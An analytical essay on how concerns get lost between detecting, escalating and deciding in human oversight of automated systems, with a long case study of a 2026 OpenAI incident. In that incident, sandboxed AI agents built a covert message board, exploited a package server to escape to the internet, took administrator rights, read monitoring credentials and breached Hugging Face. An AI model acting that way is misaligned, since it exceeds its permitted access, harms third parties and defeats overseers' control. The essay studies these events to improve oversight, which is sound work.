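# Handoffs between detection, escalation and decision in human oversight of automated systems

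## How oversight is divided between detecting, escalating and deciding

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and public agencies rely on it to catch the system's errors, and the European Union's AI Act will require it for every system it classes as high-risk. In all but the smallest organisations, one person rarely does all of this work. One person notices a problem, another passes it on, and a third has the power to change or stop the process. A correct report can get lost at any of these steps.

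In an invented case, a benefits agency uses software that compares claims for housing support with payroll records and rejects any claim where the income looks too high. The software rejects about 2,000 claims a week, and a reviewer reads a random fifty of them. One week she finds nine that should have been approved. All nine claimants are paid every four weeks, so once a year they are paid twice in the same calendar month, and the software has treated the two payments as a doubled salary. She reverses the nine rejections and emails her team leader: "Four-weekly pay is wrong again, examples attached." The team leader forwards the email to the software supplier's help desk. Some days later a technician opens the nine claims, sees that they have been approved and closes the ticket. The official who could switch the rule off never hears about the problem, and the software goes on rejecting valid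 claims.

The reviewer's part of this was *detection*: noticing the problem, which an automated monitor can also do. A monitor or reviewer often records it as a *flag*, a mark on an item that needs attention, and flags may be right or wrong. What she then sent was a *concern*, a claim that an automated process is doing, or is about to do, something wrong; from here on a concern is a correct one unless the text says otherwise. *Escalation* is passing a concern to someone with more authority, knowledge or responsibility. *Decision* is choosing whether to continue, change, pause or stop the process, and seeing that choice carried out, so an order to suspend the rule that never reached the engineers would not count. A *handoff* is the transfer of a concern, and of responsibility for it, from one party to the next, and each handoff is one link in the chain from detection to a changed process.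 ("Handoff" also names the delegation of work to AI agents, which is a different matter.)

### What has to cross a link

The reviewer has to state the claim so that a stranger could check it, as in "The software counts two four-weekly payments in one month as a doubled salary" rather than "wrong again." She also has to send the evidence as she saw it. In this case, she had overwritten the evidence she wanted the technician to see when she reversed the rejections.

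The recipient also needs to know how urgent the matter is, such as whether anyone will miss a rent payment before getting an answer, and how many cases it affects. Reviewers can easily leave out the number of cases because they see only their own sample. Nine wrongful rejections in a sample of fifty suggest about 360 a week. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 200 to 600, but even 200 calls for a different response from nine. An engineer needs the evidence and can work without the estimate, but an official considering a suspension usually needs the estimate more.

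Someone also has to take responsibility for the next step. In the invented case, the team leader and the technician each finished a task, but neither took responsibility for the concern, because the team leader believed that the supplier now had the problem and the technician believed that his job was to look at nine claims.

### Why organisations separate the functions

The most obvious reason to divide oversight is volume. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience twenty minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which left under fifteen seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading everything themselves, and all four workshop groups concluded that they could not check it all this way. They wanted to concentrate instead on borderline fails, unusual answers, and tests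 with full marks or none. They also disagreed about who was responsible for what, because the task had not specified this, and one group designed an interface that separated finding errors from fixing them. The workshops were small and recorded participants' experiences but did not measure how many errors they caught, so they show how the idea of dividing the work can arise, but not whether dividing it works.

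Public agencies face the same shortage of reviewers on a larger scale. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight of automated decisions, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), treats sampling as a practical answer where staff cannot review every decision, with welfare as one example. The paper also points out a drawback, which is that reviewers see a sampled decision only after it has taken effect. Reviewers can correct the cases in the sample, but their findings help people outside it only if they reach someone who can change the system.

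Differences in expertise also divide the functions. A benefits reviewer knows pay cycles and an engineer knows the code, but few people know both. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a preprint by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), describes how safety engineers in air traffic control bridge this gap by diagnosing what controllers report and translating it into technical specifications for developers. Some faults are also invisible to the person at the screen, such as unequal treatment of a group, which shows up across many decisions but seldom in a single one.

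Another reason to divide oversight is independence. People who run a system, or whose targets depend on it, have reasons not to find fault with it. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness when they handled an AI system's recommendations. An outside auditor or a compliance officer has less to lose by finding fault. Dividing oversight also limits who has the authority to stop a system. Switching off the benefits software would delay good claims along with bad ones, so an agency will want few people to be able to do it.

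The drawback of this separation is that the reviewer who knows the rule is wrong cannot suspend it, and the official with that power does not know about the problem. Each step also takes time. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, radiologists watch the AI tool's output continuously, while the senior clinicians who can suspend the tool review its overall performance weekly or monthly, unless an incident prompts an earlier review.

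Where that wait would be too dangerous, designers keep the functions together. In the air traffic example, aircraft in flight cannot wait for a committee to decide, so controllers and their supervisors may override a recommendation at once and disable a malfunctioning system. A person with type 1 diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump can likewise suspend the automation immediately. This deals only with the immediate danger, and if the pump's algorithm is at fault, the manufacturer has to correct it. The wearer's observation must reach the manufacturer through the same kind of chain.

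### Which failures are handoff failures

A handoff failure occurs when someone correctly identifies a concern but the process continues unchanged, either because the concern lost something it needed between one party and the next or because nobody at the receiving end took it up. Valid concerns can also keep failing to change the process for three other reasons, and all four look alike from outside.

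Reviewers may not have detected the problem. If a fault affects one rejection in a hundred, a random weekly sample of 50 rejections will contain no examples of it about 60 per cent of the time. In those weeks, reviewers cannot report the fault, however good the reporting line is. The solution is a larger or better-targeted sample.

The reviewer may also have looked at the error and still deferred to the machine, which researchers call automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly. High agreement between people and machine is harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, the Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS concedes that this could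 reflect either trust in a good tool or a failure to think.

Finally, the official may have received an accurate report of the concern and refused to act on it. For example, they may understand that some 360 valid claims fail each week but keep the software running because the manual queue would do more harm. That decision may be a bad one, but a better form or a faster email would not have changed it.

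To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know who noticed what, when, and what information the next person had. Some real cases are close to the boundary. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited overrides. Where the ban was general, it was hardly an informed refusal, because the manager had refused before any particular jobseeker's case came up and nobody with power ever considered the case. In England in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and its External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. A concern raised with such a group has reached people who may understand it perfectly, but it has not reached a decision-maker.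 Both examples come from a paper by the EDPS, which rightly discusses them as cases of overseers without real power. In both cases, concerns also failed to reach anyone who could act on them, and giving the overseer more training would not fix that.

### How current accounts treat the links

The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as at 27 July 2026) is the AI Act's provision on human oversight. It requires the supplier of a high-risk system to build it so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The list covers detection and decision but not escalation. The article refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so one person could monitor the system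 and another stop it, but it doesn't specify what the first must tell the second. On a plain reading, the benefits agency could give its reviewer a button for single claims and its official a button for the whole system, and Article 14 would not regulate the handoff between them. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, which helps most where one person holds all three functions.

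Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two people duplicate the same check and need not exchange anything, and their independence would suffer if they did. The rule also bars anyone from acting on the match until both have confirmed it, whereas Article 14 doesn't specify what happens in the meantime for other systems.

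None of this is binding yet. An amending regulation has moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For the other main group, AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail before then. The European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency. Such a standard would be a good place to specify what one overseer's report to another must contain.

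The EDPS's paper hardly deals with handoffs because it defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A footnote adds that this operator has enough authority to override those decisions, so one person can detect a problem and act on it without a handoff. The definition suits the paper's focus on the moment before a decision takes effect, and the paper covers what goes wrong at that moment well. It also involves other people at a few points. Under the "four-eyes principle", a second operator reviews the first one's decision or judges the same case in parallel. The paper also says that audits should feed into updates and training, that people affected by a decision should have channels for complaint and hear what changed as a result, and that investigators should examine how communication channels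 performed under stress after a failure. It does not say what a second operator must receive, how soon they must respond, or whose view prevails when the two disagree.

Gaube and colleagues assume the opposite, that oversight is usually distributed. Their framework, which comes closest to describing a chain, has three layers. Real-time overseers correct or halt individual outputs. Systemic overseers, such as developers, monitor performance across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Overseers in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they may flag risks they cannot mitigate to another layer.

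Under the framework's definitions, flagging a case and escalating a decision are interventions, as is halting the process. A layer can therefore intervene while the automated process continues unchanged. The test for effectiveness is stricter, because oversight must make harm less likely or less severe, and an unanswered flag does neither.

The framework includes a template in which organisations set out their escalation procedures and pathways and record the reasons for decisions. It does not require them to specify what a report must contain, when the recipient must respond, or who has to accept it. The framework's hiring example shows why these details matter. An AI system scores video interviews from 0 to 100 per cent fit, and poor audio combined with a non-native accent can cause transcription errors that lower the score. The hiring manager sees a warning about such errors and can ignore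 the score for that applicant, but only the technician or the compliance officers can stop the scoring module. A manager who notices the pattern can therefore protect her own applicants, but other managers' applicants depend on her report. The example tells her to report to both the technician and the compliance officers and lets each decide whether to intervene, so neither is required to respond.

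Filling in the template for this case alerted the authors to a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers, and they call for clearer roles. This is some evidence that writing the arrangement down exposes gaps. However, they filled in the template themselves for four domains and did not follow a concern through a working organisation. Among its examples of distributed work, their paper mentions a compliance officer who monitors communication between frontline operators and developers. In the benefits agency, such an officer might have asked why the supplier had closed the ticket.

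## Early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the early summer of 2026, a concern got lost at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work without contacting one another, and some to work without internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service OpenAI hosted internally. Agents that were stuck on their tasks used Artifactory to post messages to one another, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

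Staff at OpenAI had seen signs of the message board more than six weeks earlier. Most of what outsiders know about who saw it and what they did next comes from two OpenAI documents dated 26 August 2026, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Both give the company's own account, and OpenAI had reason to choose its words carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that same week.

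### What people knew on each date

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of unauthorized internet access. By then, agents had been leaving notes for one another for two weeks. OpenAI writes that the team observed "an agent", so the team may have seen one odd note without realizing that many agents shared the channel. It is less likely to have missed the significance of the internet access, because OpenAI had forbidden it. Neither document identifies the team or mentions anything that changed as a result. The agents continued, and by 17 June they were holding two-way exchanges on a second copy of Artifactory.

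On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which one machine tries many entry points on others to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also linked it to the use of Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents' activity continued.

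Models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so the staff who advised against stopping the run may have thought a port sweep showed the test working as intended. They also seem not to have known that, on the evening before the alert, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two accounts with those rights. OpenAI says that the responders of 5 July "this time" found an unauthorised account, which suggests that nobody had found one in June. If so, part of what went wrong on 27 June was a failure of detection.

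Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI gives two accounts of how people discovered the cause. According to the body of its report, monitoring systems triggered an alert on 5 July and responders investigated it. According to the timeline at the end, responders noticed the unusual activity while restoring the service. The accounts could both be true, but if the timeline is more accurate, people looked because a service had broken and might not have done so otherwise.

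The response on 5 July was quick. Responders found evidence of an administrator-level compromise, and OpenAI took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory. The rebuild also wiped the message board, though OpenAI acknowledges in the post that this was only a side effect.

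OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had started a new message board by that afternoon.

From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening. The company had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct but had not switched them on for these evaluations. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

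At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in accounts linked to Artifactory, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely that day and made the incident public on 21 July.

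None of the earlier sightings of the message board led anyone to Hugging Face. The alert that finally did came from a separate set of attacks, on OpenAI's own systems.

### What was "not apparent" to the leaders

According to OpenAI's report, both the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July.

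The mention of significance would seem redundant if leaders did not know that the board existed. It makes more sense if they had heard something about agents leaving files in Artifactory but did not realise that the files were messages, or that messages mattered. "Apparent" is also weaker than "known", so the sentence would be true if nobody had told the leaders anything, if somebody had told them unclearly, or if the facts were in a ticket from 27 June that nobody reopened. A rule about what to report would help if the team had stayed silent, but not if the facts were in a ticket that nobody read.

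The ticket is a real possibility because the people who traced the port sweep on 27 June were responding to a security alert. The leaders who lacked the information eight days later were responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Unless OpenAI has two separate response teams, the information did not pass from the people on call to the people in charge of the same function.

OpenAI wrote its description of 27 June in August, so "improvised message board" may be the investigators' phrase for something that the responders recorded as, for example, unexpected files in a package store. OpenAI quotes no ticket, message or note from staff, so outsiders can't tell whether the responders understood what they had found. If they did not, they had little to pass on except the raw observation.

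On its updates page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue and only later as the work of models pursuing their tasks by illegitimate means. The same thing may have happened on 5 July. Someone who sees the problem as a compromised server will repair the server, and OpenAI did that well. But nothing in its account shows that, before the restart, anyone asked people who study model behaviour why so many separate agents had been using the same trick.

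The post narrows the statement slightly, to the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident, so it remains unclear what the heads of research or the people running the evaluations knew.

Press accounts have tended to blur these distinctions. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, wrote that the company "knew as far back as late May" about the internet access, although they added that an internal team had spotted it. Before the report came out, the blogger thezvi had written in *What Happened* that OpenAI "did not notice" the same event. Both statements treat the company as a single observer, but one team noticed and the leaders who handled the July incident apparently did not know. Axios wrote that on-call staff "determined" on 27 June that the run could continue, whereas OpenAI wrote that they "advised" this, so the person they advised may have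 made the decision.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI does not disclose whom the May team told, if anyone. The team may have kept quiet, in which case nobody escalated the concern. Or it may have reported the matter to a manager who thought it unimportant, which might have been an informed decision not to act.

For 27 June, OpenAI does not say what the on-call staff knew about the May sighting or the agents' new administrator rights, who received their advice, or whether they had the authority to stop a run themselves. For 7 July, it does not say who approved the restart or what that person had read. It also does not say how many other alerts its monitoring tools raised in those weeks, which matters a great deal for judging the staff.

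OpenAI attributes some of these gaps to the report's scope. The report covers technical lessons, and OpenAI wrote in August that it was separately reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. A non-exhaustive search of material up to 20 November 2026 found no published version of that review. OpenAI has since published several other things that are easy to confuse with it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) covers a review of what agents had done to outside websites and services, not of how staff handled the warnings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, does not review the staff's handling either, but sets out the safeguards that the company now applies at each stage from training to release.

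The August report contains a plan for the response process, with triggers for escalation, a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, and clearer rights to stop and restart runs. OpenAI is blunter about the reason for the plan in the post, where it accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident, and that some of those signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The corresponding sentence in the report has "could". By writing "should", OpenAI concedes that somebody fell short of a standard, rather than only that an opportunity was missed, but it has not explained which standard it means.

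Former employees might be able to fill some of the gaps. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions, two of whom had helped investigate the intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The dispute is unresolved and concerns events after the intrusion, so it is not evidence about what happened in May or June.

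### What the outside assessment can add

OpenAI also asked two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI restricted their work to the events of 7 to 13 July. The two organisations received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke with OpenAI staff.

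According to their assessment, some 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages on the board after the evaluations restarted, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many were open in their reasoning about what they were doing and why. A person or a monitor reading even a small share of these transcripts would probably have found something alarming, so the failure after 7 July seems to have been mainly one of detection.

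The period under review began on the day of the restart, after the May sighting, the June alert and the July rebuild, and ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs. The assessment can therefore test OpenAI's account of the agents but little of its account of the staff, which leaves OpenAI as the only source on how the concern passed from person to person. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the attack.

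### The objection from hindsight

Knowing how this chronology ended can make the warnings seem obvious and the people who ignored them seem foolish. The staff on call on 27 June did not know the outcome, and they saw the port sweep among whatever else was happening that day. Investigators also work backwards from the harm, searching the records for events that led up to it and leaving out similar events that staff ignored without consequences. A company that handles its alerts sensibly could therefore produce the same chronology as one that ignores everything, if each had a single disaster.

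An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the missing cases. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 evaluations, 20 of them lead to a serious break-out, and all 20 show some warning sign. If 5 per cent of the harmless runs also show the sign, there are 499 false alarms, and a run with the sign has only about a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous. If one harmless run in a thousand shows it, there are about ten false alarms, and the chance rises to two in three. In both cases, an investigator would find the sign in the records after a disaster. Even a 4 per cent chance might justify a pause if pausing causes little disruption, but the laboratory would then have to pause about one run in twenty.

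OpenAI has not published the figures that would settle which case is closer to its own. The message board may have been an unusual sign, and port sweeps during a hacking test are presumably more common. OpenAI writes that its investigation found only "rare cases" in training where agents without a collaboration tool found ways to work together through side channels. But it made this finding after the incident, using monitors it had improved to better recognise this kind of behaviour, so the finding does not show how rare the sign seemed to staff in May. "Rare" among millions of transcripts could also still mean a great many.

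The same difficulty affects OpenAI's claim that its present monitors would have caught the agents in time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the recorded activity, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors, so we would expect them to do well on it. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay also tests only the alert, not the response to it. On 27 June an alert went off and responders found its source, but the run continued.

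A case from September is better evidence because nobody knew how it would end. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. According to Diario TI, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. The concern therefore led to a change in process. But this is one case that OpenAI chose to publicise, and it happened two months after the public disaster in July, when staff were presumably paying close attention.

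The objection rules out some common conclusions about the summer's events. Nobody can say that the on-call staff were negligent on 27 June without knowing how many similar alerts they had seen and what they knew about this one. The record also does not show that escalation would have prevented the intrusion. When the leaders learned of a compromised server, they acted within hours, but agents found a way around the repairs within two days. Better-informed leaders might have kept the evaluations off for longer, or might have restarted them with one more patch.

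The case for escalating the May observation depends much less on hindsight. The team had seen agents use internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. Anyone could have recognised this as a breach at the time, whatever it led to, and telling the people responsible for containment would have taken a few minutes. The case for stopping the training run in May is weaker, because stopping it would have been more disruptive and its value depended on how serious the breach was.

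California's attorney general has sued OpenAI. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. This argument is less vulnerable to hindsight bias because it rests on the test set-up rather than on particular warnings. It is still an allegation, and even if correct, it is mainly a criticism of the decision to run the tests that way and would not show where the concern stopped being passed on.

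The finding about the restart also holds. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, some of its staff had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the incident apparently did not know it existed. This would be true even if the agents had never touched Hugging Face, because it concerns only who had which information. The finding rests on OpenAI's word, however, and the admission is partly convenient for the company, because it concedes a failure of communication while clearing the leaders of having restarted the tests with full knowledge.

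Leaders who knew about the message board would also have had a reason to ask about the models as well as the server before they allowed the evaluations to resume. The repairs of 5 and 6 July removed the agents' shared credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator rights. But the agents had not needed a flaw to start the board, because OpenAI had given them credentials that let them write files. Some of the agents that built the new board on 8 July had been trained while the old one was in use, and OpenAI now believes that this training had reinforced their habit of improvising such channels, which rebuilding a server could not undo.

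## Which detected concerns are passed on

No organisation can send every flag to someone who can stop a process, and most flags do not need to go that far. *Triage* means sorting flags by urgency and deciding which go further. OpenAI's on-call staff were doing triage on 27 June when they traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. A correct concern can be dropped during triage because a person or software judges it unimportant. It can also be lost earlier, if whoever noticed the problem never reports it.

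### How triage works

Suppose the benefits agency in the invented case buys a monitor that checks every rejected claim and flags the ones that look wrong. Each flag must first reach a system that stores it, and this step can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that turned off the blocking and logging functions of its bioweapons safeguards on the platforms where it collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges before April 2026. The system neither recorded flagged traffic nor sent it to a reviewer, so anyone looking for it later had to search the raw transcripts.

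The agency's software then groups flags that seem to share a cause. Forty flags about four-weekly pay become one case, so the next person can see that the problem recurs. If the software groups by date or district instead, the same flags look like scattered mistakes. Grouping too broadly is also risky, because the software can add flags about a new fault to a case that someone has already closed, and the fault may go unnoticed.

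Next, the software or a member of staff scores the case by how serious the harm would be, how many people it affects and how likely the flag is to be right. The score reflects only what is visible at the time, so one odd file in a package store would score low on all three, even if it later turned out to be part of something serious.

Someone then has to assign the case. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends sending each kind of detection to the simplest mechanism that can check it. A short script can test whether two payments fell in one month, but a dispute about what counts as income needs a person who knows the rules. Assignment goes wrong when a case is nobody's responsibility. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agent behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several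 specialist teams.

Finally, the person handling the case passes it on or closes it. A common mistake is to close a flag because its source is known. Tracing a port sweep to a test explains where the traffic came from, but somebody still has to ask whether the test should be producing it.

### Why most flags are wrong

Triage would be easy if most flags were right. They usually aren't, even when the monitor is good, because real problems are rare.

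Suppose a system takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are real problems. A monitor flags 95 per cent of the problems and only 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions. That produces 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8.7 per cent of the flags are correct. A reviewer who reads 50 flags at random will find about four problems.

Four examples are enough if all 95 problems have the same cause, as the four-weekly rejections did, and the reviewer recognises the pattern and reports it. If the problems are unrelated, the other 91 go unread. A serious problem unlike any of the others has less than a 5 per cent chance of being among the 50.

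This gets worse as problems become rarer. With 10 real problems in the million instead of 100, fewer than 1 per cent of the flags are correct, and most batches of 50 contain no correct flags. A reviewer who reads several such batches will reasonably start to expect false alarms, and will still expect one when a flag is correct.

Organisations therefore put a second filter between the monitor and the reviewer. Suppose that, in the original example, this filter keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and discards 95 per cent of the false ones. About 136 flags remain, of which 63 per cent are correct. A reviewer who reads 50 of them now finds about 32 problems instead of four. The filter also discards nine or ten correct flags, which nobody will read.

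### How much AI developers review

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how the companies building the most capable AI systems usually monitor their own AI agents. After the agents have acted, separate AI models called monitors read transcripts of what they did and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

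The figures that companies disclose imply that people review very little of what automated monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures from the developers' own documents. (The "handoff" in the title is the delegation of AI research to AI agents.) In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. According to its August 2026 risk report, people review on the order of 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) a week. The ratio between the two figures is approximate because they come from separate documents, and both cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

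Anthropic's risk report describes automated filtering and summarising by an AI system as the first step, so people do not choose these 50 from the full 100,000. According to a summary of the report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers who specialise in AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to.

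The value of the human review depends on how well the filter selects the 50 flags. They may well be the 50 most worth reading, but if they were a random sample, the review would be nearly useless, because any particular flag would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filter closes about 99.95 per cent of the flags without a person having read them. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps. The most important unknown is therefore how often the filter discards a correct flag.

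Finding out whether the filter closes correct flags would take some effort. In the invented example, it closes about 960 flags, of which about ten are correct. A reviewer would have to read around 260 randomly chosen closed flags to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one correct flag.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 post that OpenAI escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding agents' trajectories for review. They estimate that people at Anthropic read about 0.0001 per cent of agent activity or less. They treat such numbers as a sign that oversight is passing from people to machines.

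The percentages don't show by themselves that too little is passed on. If 100 actions in a million are real problems, a perfect system would send people only 0.01 per cent of the activity. A better measure would be the share of real problems that reach a person who recognises them. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers that would provide this figure, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues' point about the lack of tests is better supported than the conclusion they draw from the percentages.

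### The Target breach

People can also receive a correct flag and take it no further. In late 2013, attackers stole the payment card details of about 40 million customers of Target, an American retailer. The majority staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) that the company appeared to have missed several automated warnings. Malware-detection software that Target had bought from the security firm FireEye raised alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed programs to extract the data, and again on 2 December, when the data began to leave. The theft continued until after the Justice Department contacted the company on 12 December.

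Target said at the time that its security team had evaluated the activity and judged that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. If that is accurate, the team reviewed the alerts and misjudged them. The Senate staff worked from press reports and published expert analyses, so their report can't establish what the team saw or how many other alerts arrived in the same days. That number matters for the same reason as in OpenAI's case.

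### Why people who recognise a problem do not report it

Software reports whatever its rules specify, but a person who notices a problem has to decide whether to report it. The best evidence on how often people stay silent comes from hospitals. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, of staff trained in intensive care. Any nurse or doctor on a ward may call the team when a patient meets written criteria, such as a very fast pulse, low blood pressure or a sudden loss of alertness. Because nurses record these signs anyway, researchers can count the patients who should have prompted a call, whether or not anyone made one.

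The largest trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005), randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. Over six months, staff in the hospitals with a team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others. Yet among patients who met the criteria for calling the team and later went to intensive care, staff had called it for only 30 per cent. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was similar in both groups, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.9 without. The trial doesn't show whether the teams made so little difference because staff often didn't call them or because they are less useful than their supporters hoped.

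The 30 per cent figure is also open to the objection of hindsight, because it is based on patients who did badly. Shearer, Marshall and colleagues (2012), in *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, avoided this by surveying adult patients on the wards of four Melbourne hospitals, whatever happened to them afterwards. About 4 per cent of the patients were unstable, and 42 per cent of those did not receive an appropriate response from staff. Lack of recognition explains only part of this, since about 69 per cent of the staff knew that their patient met the criteria for a call, and 76 per cent described themselves as quite or very concerned. The researchers also interviewed 91 members of staff and traced most of the missed calls to informal local rules about who calls whom, and when.

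In a survey of 351 nurses at a teaching hospital, 72 per cent said they would call the covering doctor before the medical emergency team, although the hospital's protocol was to call the team (Jones, Baldwin and colleagues, 2006, *Nurses' attitudes to a medical emergency team service in a teaching hospital*). These nurses would have reported the problem, but to someone who might be busy, junior or inclined to wait.

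The nurses also interpreted the criteria for themselves. Only 62 per cent said they would call the team for a patient who met the criteria but did not look unwell, although the protocol left no room for that judgement. Where an organisation has no written criteria, whoever notices something has to decide alone whether it is serious enough to bother someone with. OpenAI had forbidden the internet access that its staff saw in May, but when it published its report in August, it was still developing a framework for which behaviours require escalation.

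A person may also assume that somebody else has already reported the problem. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard one of the group apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who believed there were four others. Only 52 students took part, and a seizure is a much clearer emergency than an odd log entry. But anyone who sees something strange on a server that many teams share could reason the same way.

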